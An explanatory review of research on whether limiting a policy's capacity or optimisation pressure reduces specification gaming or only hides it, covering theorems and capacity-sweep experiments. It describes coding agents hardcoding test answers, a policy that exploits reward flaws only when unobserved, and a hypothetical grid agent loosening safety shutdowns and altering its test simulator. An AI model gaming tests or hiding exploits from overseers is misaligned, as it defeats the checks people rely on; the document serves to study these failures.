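# Does limiting policy capacity reduce specification gaming or just hide it?

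## What specification gaming and policy capacity are

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated goal without achieving what the people who set the goal wanted. It can arise wherever developers train a machine learning system on a score, since the score nearly always simplifies what they want. One proposed remedy is to limit the system instead of changing the score. Developers keep the system small, or let training change it only slightly, hoping it never learns to game the score.

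Coding agents, which are language models that can read, write and run files, provide a clear example of specification gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives an agent a folder containing a programming problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with expected answers, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent is supposed to write a program that solves the problem for any valid input, but it can instead open the test file and copy the answers into a table. The resulting program passes every test by looking up the stored answers and is useless on any other input. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) calls this hardcoding, and applies the term to any lookup that returns a stored value where the program should compute one. Hardcoding also works on large projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and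 colleagues, 2026) describes a C "compiler" that an agent built as a table of stored outputs.

### Policies, rewards and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the policy as a function π that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its value, J(π), is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the coding case, the policy is the language model, and the program it writes, including the table, is its output. Limiting the policy's size therefore does not directly limit the table's size.

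Developers train on a proxy reward, which is something they can measure, such as the share of visible tests that a program passes. The true reward is what they actually want. In an experiment, "true reward" means the best independent measurement of this that the experimenters have, and they keep it out of training. That measurement is imperfect too. Zhao and colleagues use held-out tests, which the agent never sees, but they warn that these tests are also finite, so a small gap between the visible and held-out scores does not prove that a program is correct.

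*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams to explain why the true and proxy rewards diverge. Students who know a subject tend to pass exams in it, so marks are a fair sign of knowledge. When the stakes are high enough, some students cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For a policy in training, it predicts that the true reward will rise with the proxy at first, then fall as the proxy keeps rising.

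An exploit is a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without earning true reward. The table of test answers is one example. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

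Much of the literature calls specification gaming "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming among that term's synonyms and close relatives. The definitions differ in strictness. Krakovna and colleagues include any behaviour that meets the letter of the specification but misses the intended outcome, while the formal definition in Skalse and colleagues requires true reward to fall as the proxy rises. A policy that goes from writing nothing to writing a lookup table meets only the looser definition, because its true reward stays at zero. Overoptimisation is the stricter case, where further gains in proxy reward come with falling true reward.

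A program can fail the true test without gaming the specification, for example when it is a genuine attempt at the task but mishandles an unusual input. Gabor and colleagues also use a middle category for programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed guess for large ones. They call these programs undesirable but do not call them reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" a proxy to mean running a search that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward, but does not necessarily find the best one. So if training ends and no exploit has appeared, the policy may have lacked the capacity for one, or the search may not have reached one yet.

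### What "limiting capacity" can mean

Policy capacity is the range of behaviours that a policy can represent. A straight line can fit only straight-line data, while a high-degree polynomial can fit many shapes. A neural network's range similarly grows with its size and depends on its structure. For some simple networks, theorists can calculate this relation using the VC-dimension, which is the largest number of points that a network can label in every possible way. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) cites the result that the VC-dimension of a network of on-off units equals its number of connections, up to logarithmic factors.

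Limiting a policy's capacity can mean several things. The simplest is using a network with fewer parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Such a network can represent fewer functions, regardless of how long it trains.

Developers can also keep a large network and train only a small part of it. The usual tool is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to frozen weights, whose rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. An adapter limits what training can add, but the network keeps the abilities it already had. A language model trained on a lot of code can presumably write a lookup table before reinforcement learning starts.

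Sparsity means most weights are zero. If those weights are fixed at zero before training, the effect is much like that of a smaller network. If developers instead prune a network after training, the policy may already contain the exploit, and pruning may or may not remove it.

Another approach keeps the network the same size but limits how far training can move the policy. Reinforcement learning on language models usually starts from a model that already behaves acceptably, called the reference policy. Developers either stop training early or subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the two policies' output distributions.

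A penalty or an early stop limits optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or search pushes a policy towards higher proxy reward. It does not limit capacity, because the network can still represent the exploit, but it makes the exploit harder for training to reach. Roughly, if an exploit would earn 5 extra points of proxy reward and the penalty for moving that far is 8 points, training will leave the policy where it is. If the penalty were halved, the same network, with the same trainable weights, would move to the exploit. Karwowski and colleagues separate pressure from capacity by defining pressure as λ = e^(−α), where α is the strength of the regularisation, which in their set-up pulls the policy towards random behaviour. Pressure runs from near 0 when α is large to near 1 when α is small, while the set of possible policies stays the same.

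Much of the literature does not separate capacity from pressure. This is understandable, because a firm cap on the distance from the reference policy can also be described as a smaller set of policies to choose from. Learning theorists routinely treat such constraints as limits on capacity. Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, ask how far weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can control capacity even in a network of unlimited size. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a particle physics paper, draws the standard distinction between representational capacity, which depends on things like the number of parameters, and effective capacity, which also depends on the data, the regularisation and the optimisation method.

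Work on specification gaming uses the broader notion. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies, which depends on model size, training steps, the action space and the observation space. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) names closeness to a base policy and early stopping as the two usual ways of "constraining capabilities". It also proves that a suitably constrained agent can do better than one that knows nothing. The proof reduces optimisation pressure without shrinking the set of policies, so the theorem does not support using small networks.

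The difference matters when choosing a limit because a small network stays small in later training and use, while a limit on optimization pressure applies only to one training run. That limit no longer holds if another team trains the model further, or if a user samples a hundred outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

### The two claims

The case for limits rests on the claim that a smaller policy cannot find the exploit or cannot carry it out. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, given a slightly wrong specification, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer meant. Marklund and colleagues go further, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that avoiding this requires constraining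 its capabilities.

Finding an exploit and carrying it out are separate abilities. A weak model might be able to write a lookup table when shown how but never think of doing so in training, or it might think of the idea but write the table incorrectly. In either case, the claim that limiting capacity reduces gaming depends on the exploit being harder than the intended task, and often it isn't. Flipping a Lego block takes less skill than stacking one, so a limit tight enough to prevent flipping would probably prevent stacking first. Copying test answers is likewise easier than solving a hard programming problem.

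The opposing claim is that limiting the policy leaves the reward as flawed as it was, so the problem returns when someone lifts the limit. Krakovna and colleagues conclude from the same observation about good and poor algorithms that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

Both claims can be true. While a limit is in force, it may stop one policy from gaming its reward, yet leave that reward open to gaming by the next, larger policy. This should worry a developer little if a controller will run unchanged for ten years, but a great deal if a larger language model, trained on the same reward, will replace the current one within months.

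### Three senses of "hidden"

Saying that a limit merely hides specification gaming can mean three things: an unexercised flaw, a withheld exploit, or unmeasured gaming.

An unexercised flaw is an error in the reward that no policy within the limit exploits. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the others. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from the two rooms to the attic therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable when the available policies allow such a switch.

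If the robot in their example had a battery that lasted for only one room, it could clean the attic (proxy reward 1, true reward 1), clean the bedroom or the kitchen (0 and 1), or do nothing (0 and 0). No switch among these options raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so the pair would be unhackable even though neither reward had changed. With a bigger battery, it would be hackable again. A limit on the policy never repairs the reward, so the most it can do by itself is keep the policy from exploiting the flaw. This does reduce gaming by the policy in use. To find any flaw that the limit hides, testers have to lift the limit by training a larger policy, or the same one under more optimization pressure, on the same proxy and measuring the true reward.

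A withheld exploit is one that the policy has learned but does not use under observation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how a policy with enough knowledge of its own situation could behave as intended most of the time and exploit the reward's flaws only where it predicts that nobody will detect it. An exploit may also stay hidden because it appears only on a kind of input that the evaluation leaves out. Training a new, larger policy would reveal nothing about either case. Testers have to try to elicit the exploit from the existing policy by varying the situation and the apparent chance of detection, or look for it in the network's internals. A small network may be less likely to hide exploits deliberately, because Ngo and colleagues expect the necessary self-knowledge mainly in the most capable policies. This does not apply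 to a small adapter on a large model, since the frozen weights retain the large model's knowledge.

In unmeasured gaming, the policy games the proxy openly, but the measurement doesn't detect it. Held-out tests will usually expose a program that looks up stored answers to the visible tests, but may miss one that returns 0 for every large input if 0 is also the right answer for most large inputs in the held-out set. Gabor and colleagues found similar shortcuts that passed every held-out test. Ngo and colleagues add that correction can make the problem worse, because supervisors who penalise the gaming they catch also teach the policy which gaming goes unnoticed, and then struggle to tell better behaviour from subtler gaming. The remedy is to keep the policy fixed and change the measurement, either by using tests written independently of the first set or by having someone read the code.

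## Working out whether a smaller policy could help

Whether a smaller policy makes a flawed reward safer depends on how the proxy and the true reward rank the behaviours the policy can still represent. Theorists have worked out several cases.

### When a proxy can mislead

As with the cleaning robot, two rewards are hackable when a change of policy can raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues define this relative to an environment and a set of policies, which must contain policies π and π′ such that

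J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

An unhackable proxy can still be crude. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so a switch that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would be hackable. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom would raise the proxy from 1 to 2 but lower the true reward from 3 to 2.5.

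Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it cannot guide training. An equivalent proxy ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, so it has no flaw to exploit. The useful case would be an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no such proxy exists for the set of all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose their actions at random. A policy's value is a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ R(s,a)F(s,a), where F(s,a) counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If these counts serve as the policy's coordinates, the value under each reward rises fastest in a particular direction. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and the set of all stochastic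 policies contains policies that differ by that step.

The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, roughly a region with volume in policy space. This includes sets a developer might hope were safe, such as all policies within a fixed margin of the best score, or all policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Discarding badly performing policies therefore does not make a flawed proxy unhackable.

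Finite sets of policies are more promising. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set and any true reward, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in order along the line, ranks them in reverse or ties them all, so every proxy is equivalent to the true reward, hackable or trivial.

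The proof starts from the true reward and gradually turns it into its opposite, so that every ranking of policies eventually reverses. The unhackable proxy is the reward at the point where the first ranking is about to reverse, when some policies tie but none have swapped places.

This guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be suitable. The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, yet the proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the set of policies or limiting optimisation, unless developers use alternatives such as quantilizers, which sample from the better part of a trusted policy's behaviour instead of maximising a reward. Their theorems support only the weaker claim that a guarantee requires some restriction,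 and not every restriction provides one.

### Whether a small network counts as a finite set

A small neural network does not usefully meet the finite-set condition. Its weights vary continuously, so even a network with one adjustable weight can represent infinitely many policies. Computers store weights with limited precision, which makes the number finite, but this helps little. Values change smoothly with the weights, so a hackable pair stays hackable when its weights are rounded finely enough.

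The theorem about open sets usually does not apply either. For each state, the space of policies has one dimension fewer than the number of actions. A language model's state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ states from ten-token texts alone. The policies that a network with a trillion weights can represent form a surface of at most a trillion dimensions, which has no volume in that space. Neither theorem covers language models, large or small, so shrinking a model does not move it from the discouraging case to the encouraging one.

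Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can be either hackable or unhackable on these in-between sets. To put numbers on their construction, suppose behaviours A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 1. A policy can either do A or choose randomly between B and C with any odds. Every mixture of B and C has a proxy reward of 1, so only switching to A raises it. A also has the highest true reward, so this pair of rewards is unhackable.

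Now suppose the policy can mix A with B or A with C instead. Doing A one time in five and B otherwise earns 1.2 on both rewards. Doing A half the time and C otherwise earns 1.5 on the proxy and 1.0 on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Both sets contain the same three pure behaviours and differ only in the mixtures they allow.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more direct test, based on slopes. If changing a policy in some direction raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other, small steps forwards and backwards in that direction produce a hackable pair of policies. The paper's lemma concerns open sets of policies, but the same reasoning works for a network's weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and at some setting the proxy's slope is (1, 0) and the true reward's slope is (0.9, 0.4). These slopes are only 24 degrees apart, but moving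 the weights in the direction (1, −3) raises the proxy at a rate of 1 and lowers the true reward at a rate of 0.3. To be unhackable, the network would need the two slopes to point in the same direction at every setting where neither is zero. Almost no network will satisfy this, whether it has a thousand weights or a billion.

So calling a proxy "hackable" is a weak criticism. In the two-weight example, training that follows the proxy's slope moves along (1, 0), which raises the true reward at a rate of 0.9. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest counting only disagreements above a certain size, or weighting each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

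A narrower question, closer to what a developer wants to know, is whether training has improved the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies, the optimised policy and the reference policy, and proves that its proxy is unhackable on that set. However, the result covers only that one trained policy, not those that further training would produce.

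### Four behaviours and three sizes of policy

A small invented example shows how a limit can help or hurt. Suppose that four behaviours are possible in some task:

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Modest honest work | 5 | 5 |
| Good honest work | 8 | 8 |
| Crude exploit | 6 | 0 |
| Subtle exploit | 10 | 1 |

Suppose also that training finds whichever available behaviour has the highest proxy reward. Three sizes of policy then give these results:

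| Policy | Behaviours it can represent | Behaviour it learns | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Modest work, crude exploit | Crude exploit | 0 |
| Medium | Modest work, crude exploit, good work | Good work | 8 |
| Large | All four | Subtle exploit | 1 |

Shrinking the large policy to medium size raises the true reward from 1 to 8, but shrinking it again eliminates that gain. A developer who tested only the small and large policies would conclude that size hardly matters, while one who tested only the medium and large policies might keep shrinking the policy.

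Whether a limit helps depends on which behaviours it removes, not how many. The small policy has two behaviours and earns 0. A policy restricted to modest and good honest work would also have two, but would earn 8. Setting a parameter count does not ensure that a developer gets the second pair.

All three sizes are hackable under the strict definition, since each allows the switch from modest work to the crude exploit. The two-policy comparison distinguishes between them, because with modest work as the reference policy, training raises the true reward at medium size and lowers it at the other two.

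The assumption about training is optimistic. A medium policy that starts with modest work might move to the crude exploit, because it scores 6 rather than 5, and get stuck there. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, and that behaviour can change suddenly when the search improves. A large policy might do good work for a long time before it finds the subtle exploit. Its true reward would then fall from 8 to 1 in one step, like the phase transitions that experimenters have observed.

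Marklund and colleagues study a setting that favours limiting capacity, because simple or random behaviour is safe and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable agent, rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests, might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that its code still passed.

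Even in that world, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues that a suitably constrained agent can beat an uninformed one has the same gap as the theorem for finite sets. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, their theorem guarantees that some proxy will work, but not necessarily the designer's.

### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies are flawed because they omit something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L valuable attributes and a proxy that depends on only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can get.

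They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table gives one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
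|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system has put too little into revenue and engagement. Past the middle stage, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh further gains in revenue and engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever optimisation of such a proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world a long way in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. The second condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. In the table, the floor at zero limits the loss.

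These results assume that the agent eventually maximises the proxy, so they don't apply to a policy too weak to do that. An ideal limit would stop the recommender at the middle stage, but there is no particular reason to expect a smaller network to stop there. A ranking model with a single weight on predicted clicks may be enough to crowd out diverse content, and protecting diversity could well require a larger model.

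Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a fix that restricts what the agent may affect. If the attributes omitted from the proxy stay constant, and proxy reward depends on the others in the same way as true reward, every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward. But the restriction can also prevent improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.4, revenue and engagement cannot rise above 3 each, so true reward stays at 18.8 instead of reaching 20. The fix is also hard to implement, because the designer would have to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what they all are.

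Staying close to the starting point can also help if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin and the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a measured one. The recommender's proxy meets the first condition until all four attributes reach 5. If the agent is inefficient, even a tiny step can be harmful, because the agent might give up a lot of diversity for slightly more revenue.

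In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output when the evaluation measures only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and typically puts in less. The proof holds for a budget of any size, so it is directly relevant to whether a weaker agent would be safer.

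Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives the unmeasured quality half the weight of the measured one, it will spend 80% of its effort on the measured quality, although an even split would be best. Cutting the budget to a quarter halves both qualities but leaves the split at 80–20, so the weaker agent is less useful and just as distorted. Wang and Huang do conjecture, but do not prove, that agents beyond a certain capability threshold start to degrade the evaluation system itself.

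### Whether potential gaming grows with parameter count

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) present a theorem that ties gaming to the number of parameters. They train a language model to translate planning tasks from English into a formal language, so that a separate program called a solver can find a plan. The reward depends on whether the solver succeeds, so the model can game it by writing down an easier problem than the one described, for example by dropping part of the goal.

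The model plays three roles. An Actor writes the translation, a Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an Editor repairs failed attempts. The theorem compares three separate networks with one network that shares about 95% of its weights across the roles.

It considers a small change to the weights and asks how much this could raise the Actor's reward beyond what better translations would explain. If J_A is the Actor's objective, C is expected correctness and a is a positive constant, the "hacking gradient" is

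g = ∇J_A − a∇C.

The largest possible gain from a step of length 1 equals the length of g. Zhang and colleagues assume that g is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, with independent components that each have mean zero and standard deviation σ. For an Actor with P weights, the expected length of g is then about σ√P. An Actor with a hundredth as many weights would have a tenth of the largest possible gain.

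With shared weights, only the h weights private to the Actor count toward the theorem's bound, which is then σ√h. Those h weights are about 1.67% of the network, so the bound is roughly 7.7 times lower than for a separate Actor as large as the whole network.

The square root comes entirely from the isotropy assumption. The squared length of g is the sum of P squared components, so it grows in proportion to P only if each added weight contributes as much as the existing ones. If an exploit depends on a single direction with a slope of 5, the potential gain is 5 in a network of any size that contains that direction. If σ instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√P as networks grow, the potential gain stays constant. σ is an input to the theorem, which does not establish how σ changes with network size.

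A mean of zero is also a doubtful assumption. A reward that consistently favors easier goals should push the weights in a consistent direction, which a random gradient would not do.

Even under isotropy, a growing hacking gain does not necessarily mean a loss of true reward. If a step raises the Actor's reward by 3 and correctness by 1, the hacking gain with a = 1 is 2, even though the translations have improved. The theorem also concerns the worst single step, while training takes many steps and follows the reward's gradient.

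The advantage of sharing weights also assumes that the Judge's and Editor's gradients together cover every direction in the shared part of the network. If they miss k directions, the bound rises to σ√(h + k). The main training run used about 12,000 solver interactions. If each supplied one gradient for the Judge and one for the Editor, those gradients would span at most about 24,000 of more than six billion directions. The assumption concerns an average over all tasks, which could cover more directions, but k might still be large enough to remove most of the advantage.

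Zhang and colleagues did not train the system at several sizes, so their experiments do not test the square-root law. They tried three separate seven-billion-parameter models on a planning benchmark with disguised names, where success fell from 71% to 0%, and they regard this as consistent with the theorem. But success here means satisfying the solver, so a model that had learned to game the solver would score well while producing unfaithful translations. A score of 0% suggests that the separate models learned neither the task nor an exploit.

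Their other results show a large improvement in faithfulness without a smaller model. When they removed the Judge, 44.1% of outputs satisfied the solver but only 29.4% were also faithful to the task, so the hack rate (the share of outputs that pass the proxy but fail the true test) was 14.7%. With the Judge, 70.8% satisfied the solver and 66.3% were also faithful, so the hack rate was 4.5%. Some of the unfaithful outputs were probably mistakes rather than gaming, but the improvement came from changing how the model was trained.

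## Measuring gaming as capacity grows: the 2022 sweep

Theory does not settle whether a smaller policy will game a flawed reward less, so developers have to measure it. The usual experiment is a capacity sweep, in which experimenters fix the task and the proxy reward, train policies of several sizes, and record the proxy and true reward each one earns. Pan and colleagues ran an influential early sweep in 2022, when researchers had many anecdotes about gaming but had not systematically studied how it changes with capability. Their policies were small networks that learned in simulators, very different from today's language models. But researchers still use the study's environments, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites its classification of flawed proxies.

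In a sweep, neither proxy reward nor true reward is very informative alone. If true reward falls as policies grow while proxy reward rises, the larger policies are probably gaming the proxy. If both fall, the larger networks may simply have trained badly. If both rise, no policy in the tested range has exploited the flaw badly enough to matter.

### Four environments and nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of some cars, while the rest follow a model of human driving. In the COVID task, the policy tightens, relaxes or maintains social distancing rules for a population. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the policy flies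 a plane along a river and sees only the pixels on the screen.

They gave these tasks nine flawed proxies of three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right things but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too lightly. A proxy with an ontological error measures a concept differently from the true reward, for example by using average speed instead of commute time to represent congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors traffic on its highways but not on its local streets.

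| Task | Kind of flaw | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
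| COVID | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to health | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalises shooting | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Each training run used two networks of the same size. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or action. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor.

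True reward fell as the policy got larger in five of the nine cases. Four of those were phase transitions, in which true reward fell sharply and the policy's behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often flawed rewards cause trouble in practice.

### The highway merge

The clearest transition came in a highway merge. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. Small policies drove the controlled car down the on-ramp and into the traffic, as the designers intended. Policies beyond a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. This raised average speed, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

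Stopping the ramp car can raise both average speed and average commute time, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten cars, including the one on the ramp, each have one kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, all ten average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the ramp car is still there when the simulation ends after 300 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, and average commute time rises from 50 to 66 seconds.

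Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reproduced this exploit in *Correlated Proxies*. They trained policies on the merge at a single size, four layers of 512 units, in five runs with different random seeds. The median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitated human driving and −930 for one trained on the true reward. However, they tuned their training settings so that gaming would occur. Their result therefore confirms that the exploit exists and lowers the true reward, but it doesn't show that a policy of this size would normally find it.

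### COVID rules, insulin and Riverraid

In the COVID task, the proxy combines public health with the severity of restrictions but omits political cost, the kind of omitted attribute that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. Pan and colleagues found that larger policies tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewards. True reward fell because people may resent restrictions that arrive before clear signs of an outbreak.

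Whether that counts as gaming depends on how much weight the political downside of early restrictions deserves. Some public health officials would probably prefer the larger policy. The merge example is more convincing because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on the ramp indefinitely.

The glucose case is even more doubtful. The proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk, while the true reward reflects what treatment, including hospital visits, is expected to cost a patient with little money. Larger policies lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, treatment under the larger policies cost more overall. True reward declined steadily with size, with no transition, presumably because a policy can increase insulin by small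 amounts, while a car can't partly merge.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles roughly reversed. Their true reward was the patient's health, and their proxy put the cost of insulin first. A policy trained on that proxy did far worse for the patient than a standard controller. Both experiments show that optimising one aim can damage another, but whether this counts as "gaming" depends on which aim the experimenters call true. Readers of a sweep should therefore check whether they agree with that choice before looking at the curves.

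Riverraid is a counterexample to the idea that more capability means more gaming. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's ordinary score, which players usually raise by destroying enemies. Larger policies shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, and both rewards rose with policy size. Some policies still gamed the proxy by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which let them survive without shooting.

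### Other measures of capability

A larger network is not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also held network size fixed and varied capability in three other ways.

When a Riverraid policy was trained for longer on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell. The same kind of proxy had looked harmless when only network size was varied, so a clean result in a size sweep may mean only that the policies have not yet exploited the flaw.

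In the traffic task, the sweep varied how finely the policy could control a car by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, proxy reward stayed roughly constant and true reward fell. In the COVID task, the sweep gave the policy better information by testing more of the population at random. Proxy reward again barely changed, and true reward fell slightly.

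The action and observation results are weaker evidence of gaming than the merge results, because the more capable policies lost true reward without a clear gain in proxy reward, whereas larger policies in the merge gained proxy reward at the expense of true reward. The loss still matters to anyone who expects better sensors or finer control to improve results, but it does not meet the strict definition of overoptimisation.

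### Why a good correlation did not prevent gaming

To check whether their proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, once for a version from the first 1% of training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive, and often strong, even where gaming occurred. It was lower after training but still high. The only negative correlation came from the traffic task with an ontological error.

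A proxy can correlate positively with the true reward and still be gamed, because the correlation describes runs of one policy and training replaces that policy with another. Among policies that merge, runs with higher average speed also have shorter commutes, but collecting more of these runs doesn't show what happens when the car never merges. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of gaming reflects this. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. A developer who validates a proxy on the current system's behaviour therefore learns how good it is for that system, and should expect to validate it again after training.

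### Whether size caused the gaming

When proxy reward rises and true reward falls, poor training of the larger networks is an unlikely explanation. But the result does not show that the small policies were unable to represent the exploit. In the merge task, they more likely failed to find it, because stopping a car is about the simplest thing a driving policy can do.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the hacking capacity of a set of policies as the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any policy in the set, whether or not training would find that policy. Adding policies to the set can raise this number but never lower it. A sweep instead measures the one policy that training found at each size, and that policy can get better or worse as size increases.

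Work on ordinary control tasks suggests this difference is large. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank the actor and left the critic unchanged. Their smallest actor had two hidden layers of 8 units, with about 1% of the usual number of weights. Small actors generally did worse, but much of the loss came from the data they collected. These actors varied their actions less, and their critics underestimated the rewards available. When the smallest actor learned from data that a full-size actor had collected, its performance generally improved on the tasks where shrinking had hurt most. Changing how training combined the estimates of two critics also helped, and on some tasks small actors then outperformed the full-size actor trained the standard way.

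None of those tasks had a deliberately flawed proxy, but a small policy that looks safe under one training method might similarly find an exploit under another that explores better. A developer who relied on the size limit would then lose its protection by upgrading the training algorithm, even if the policy stayed the same size.

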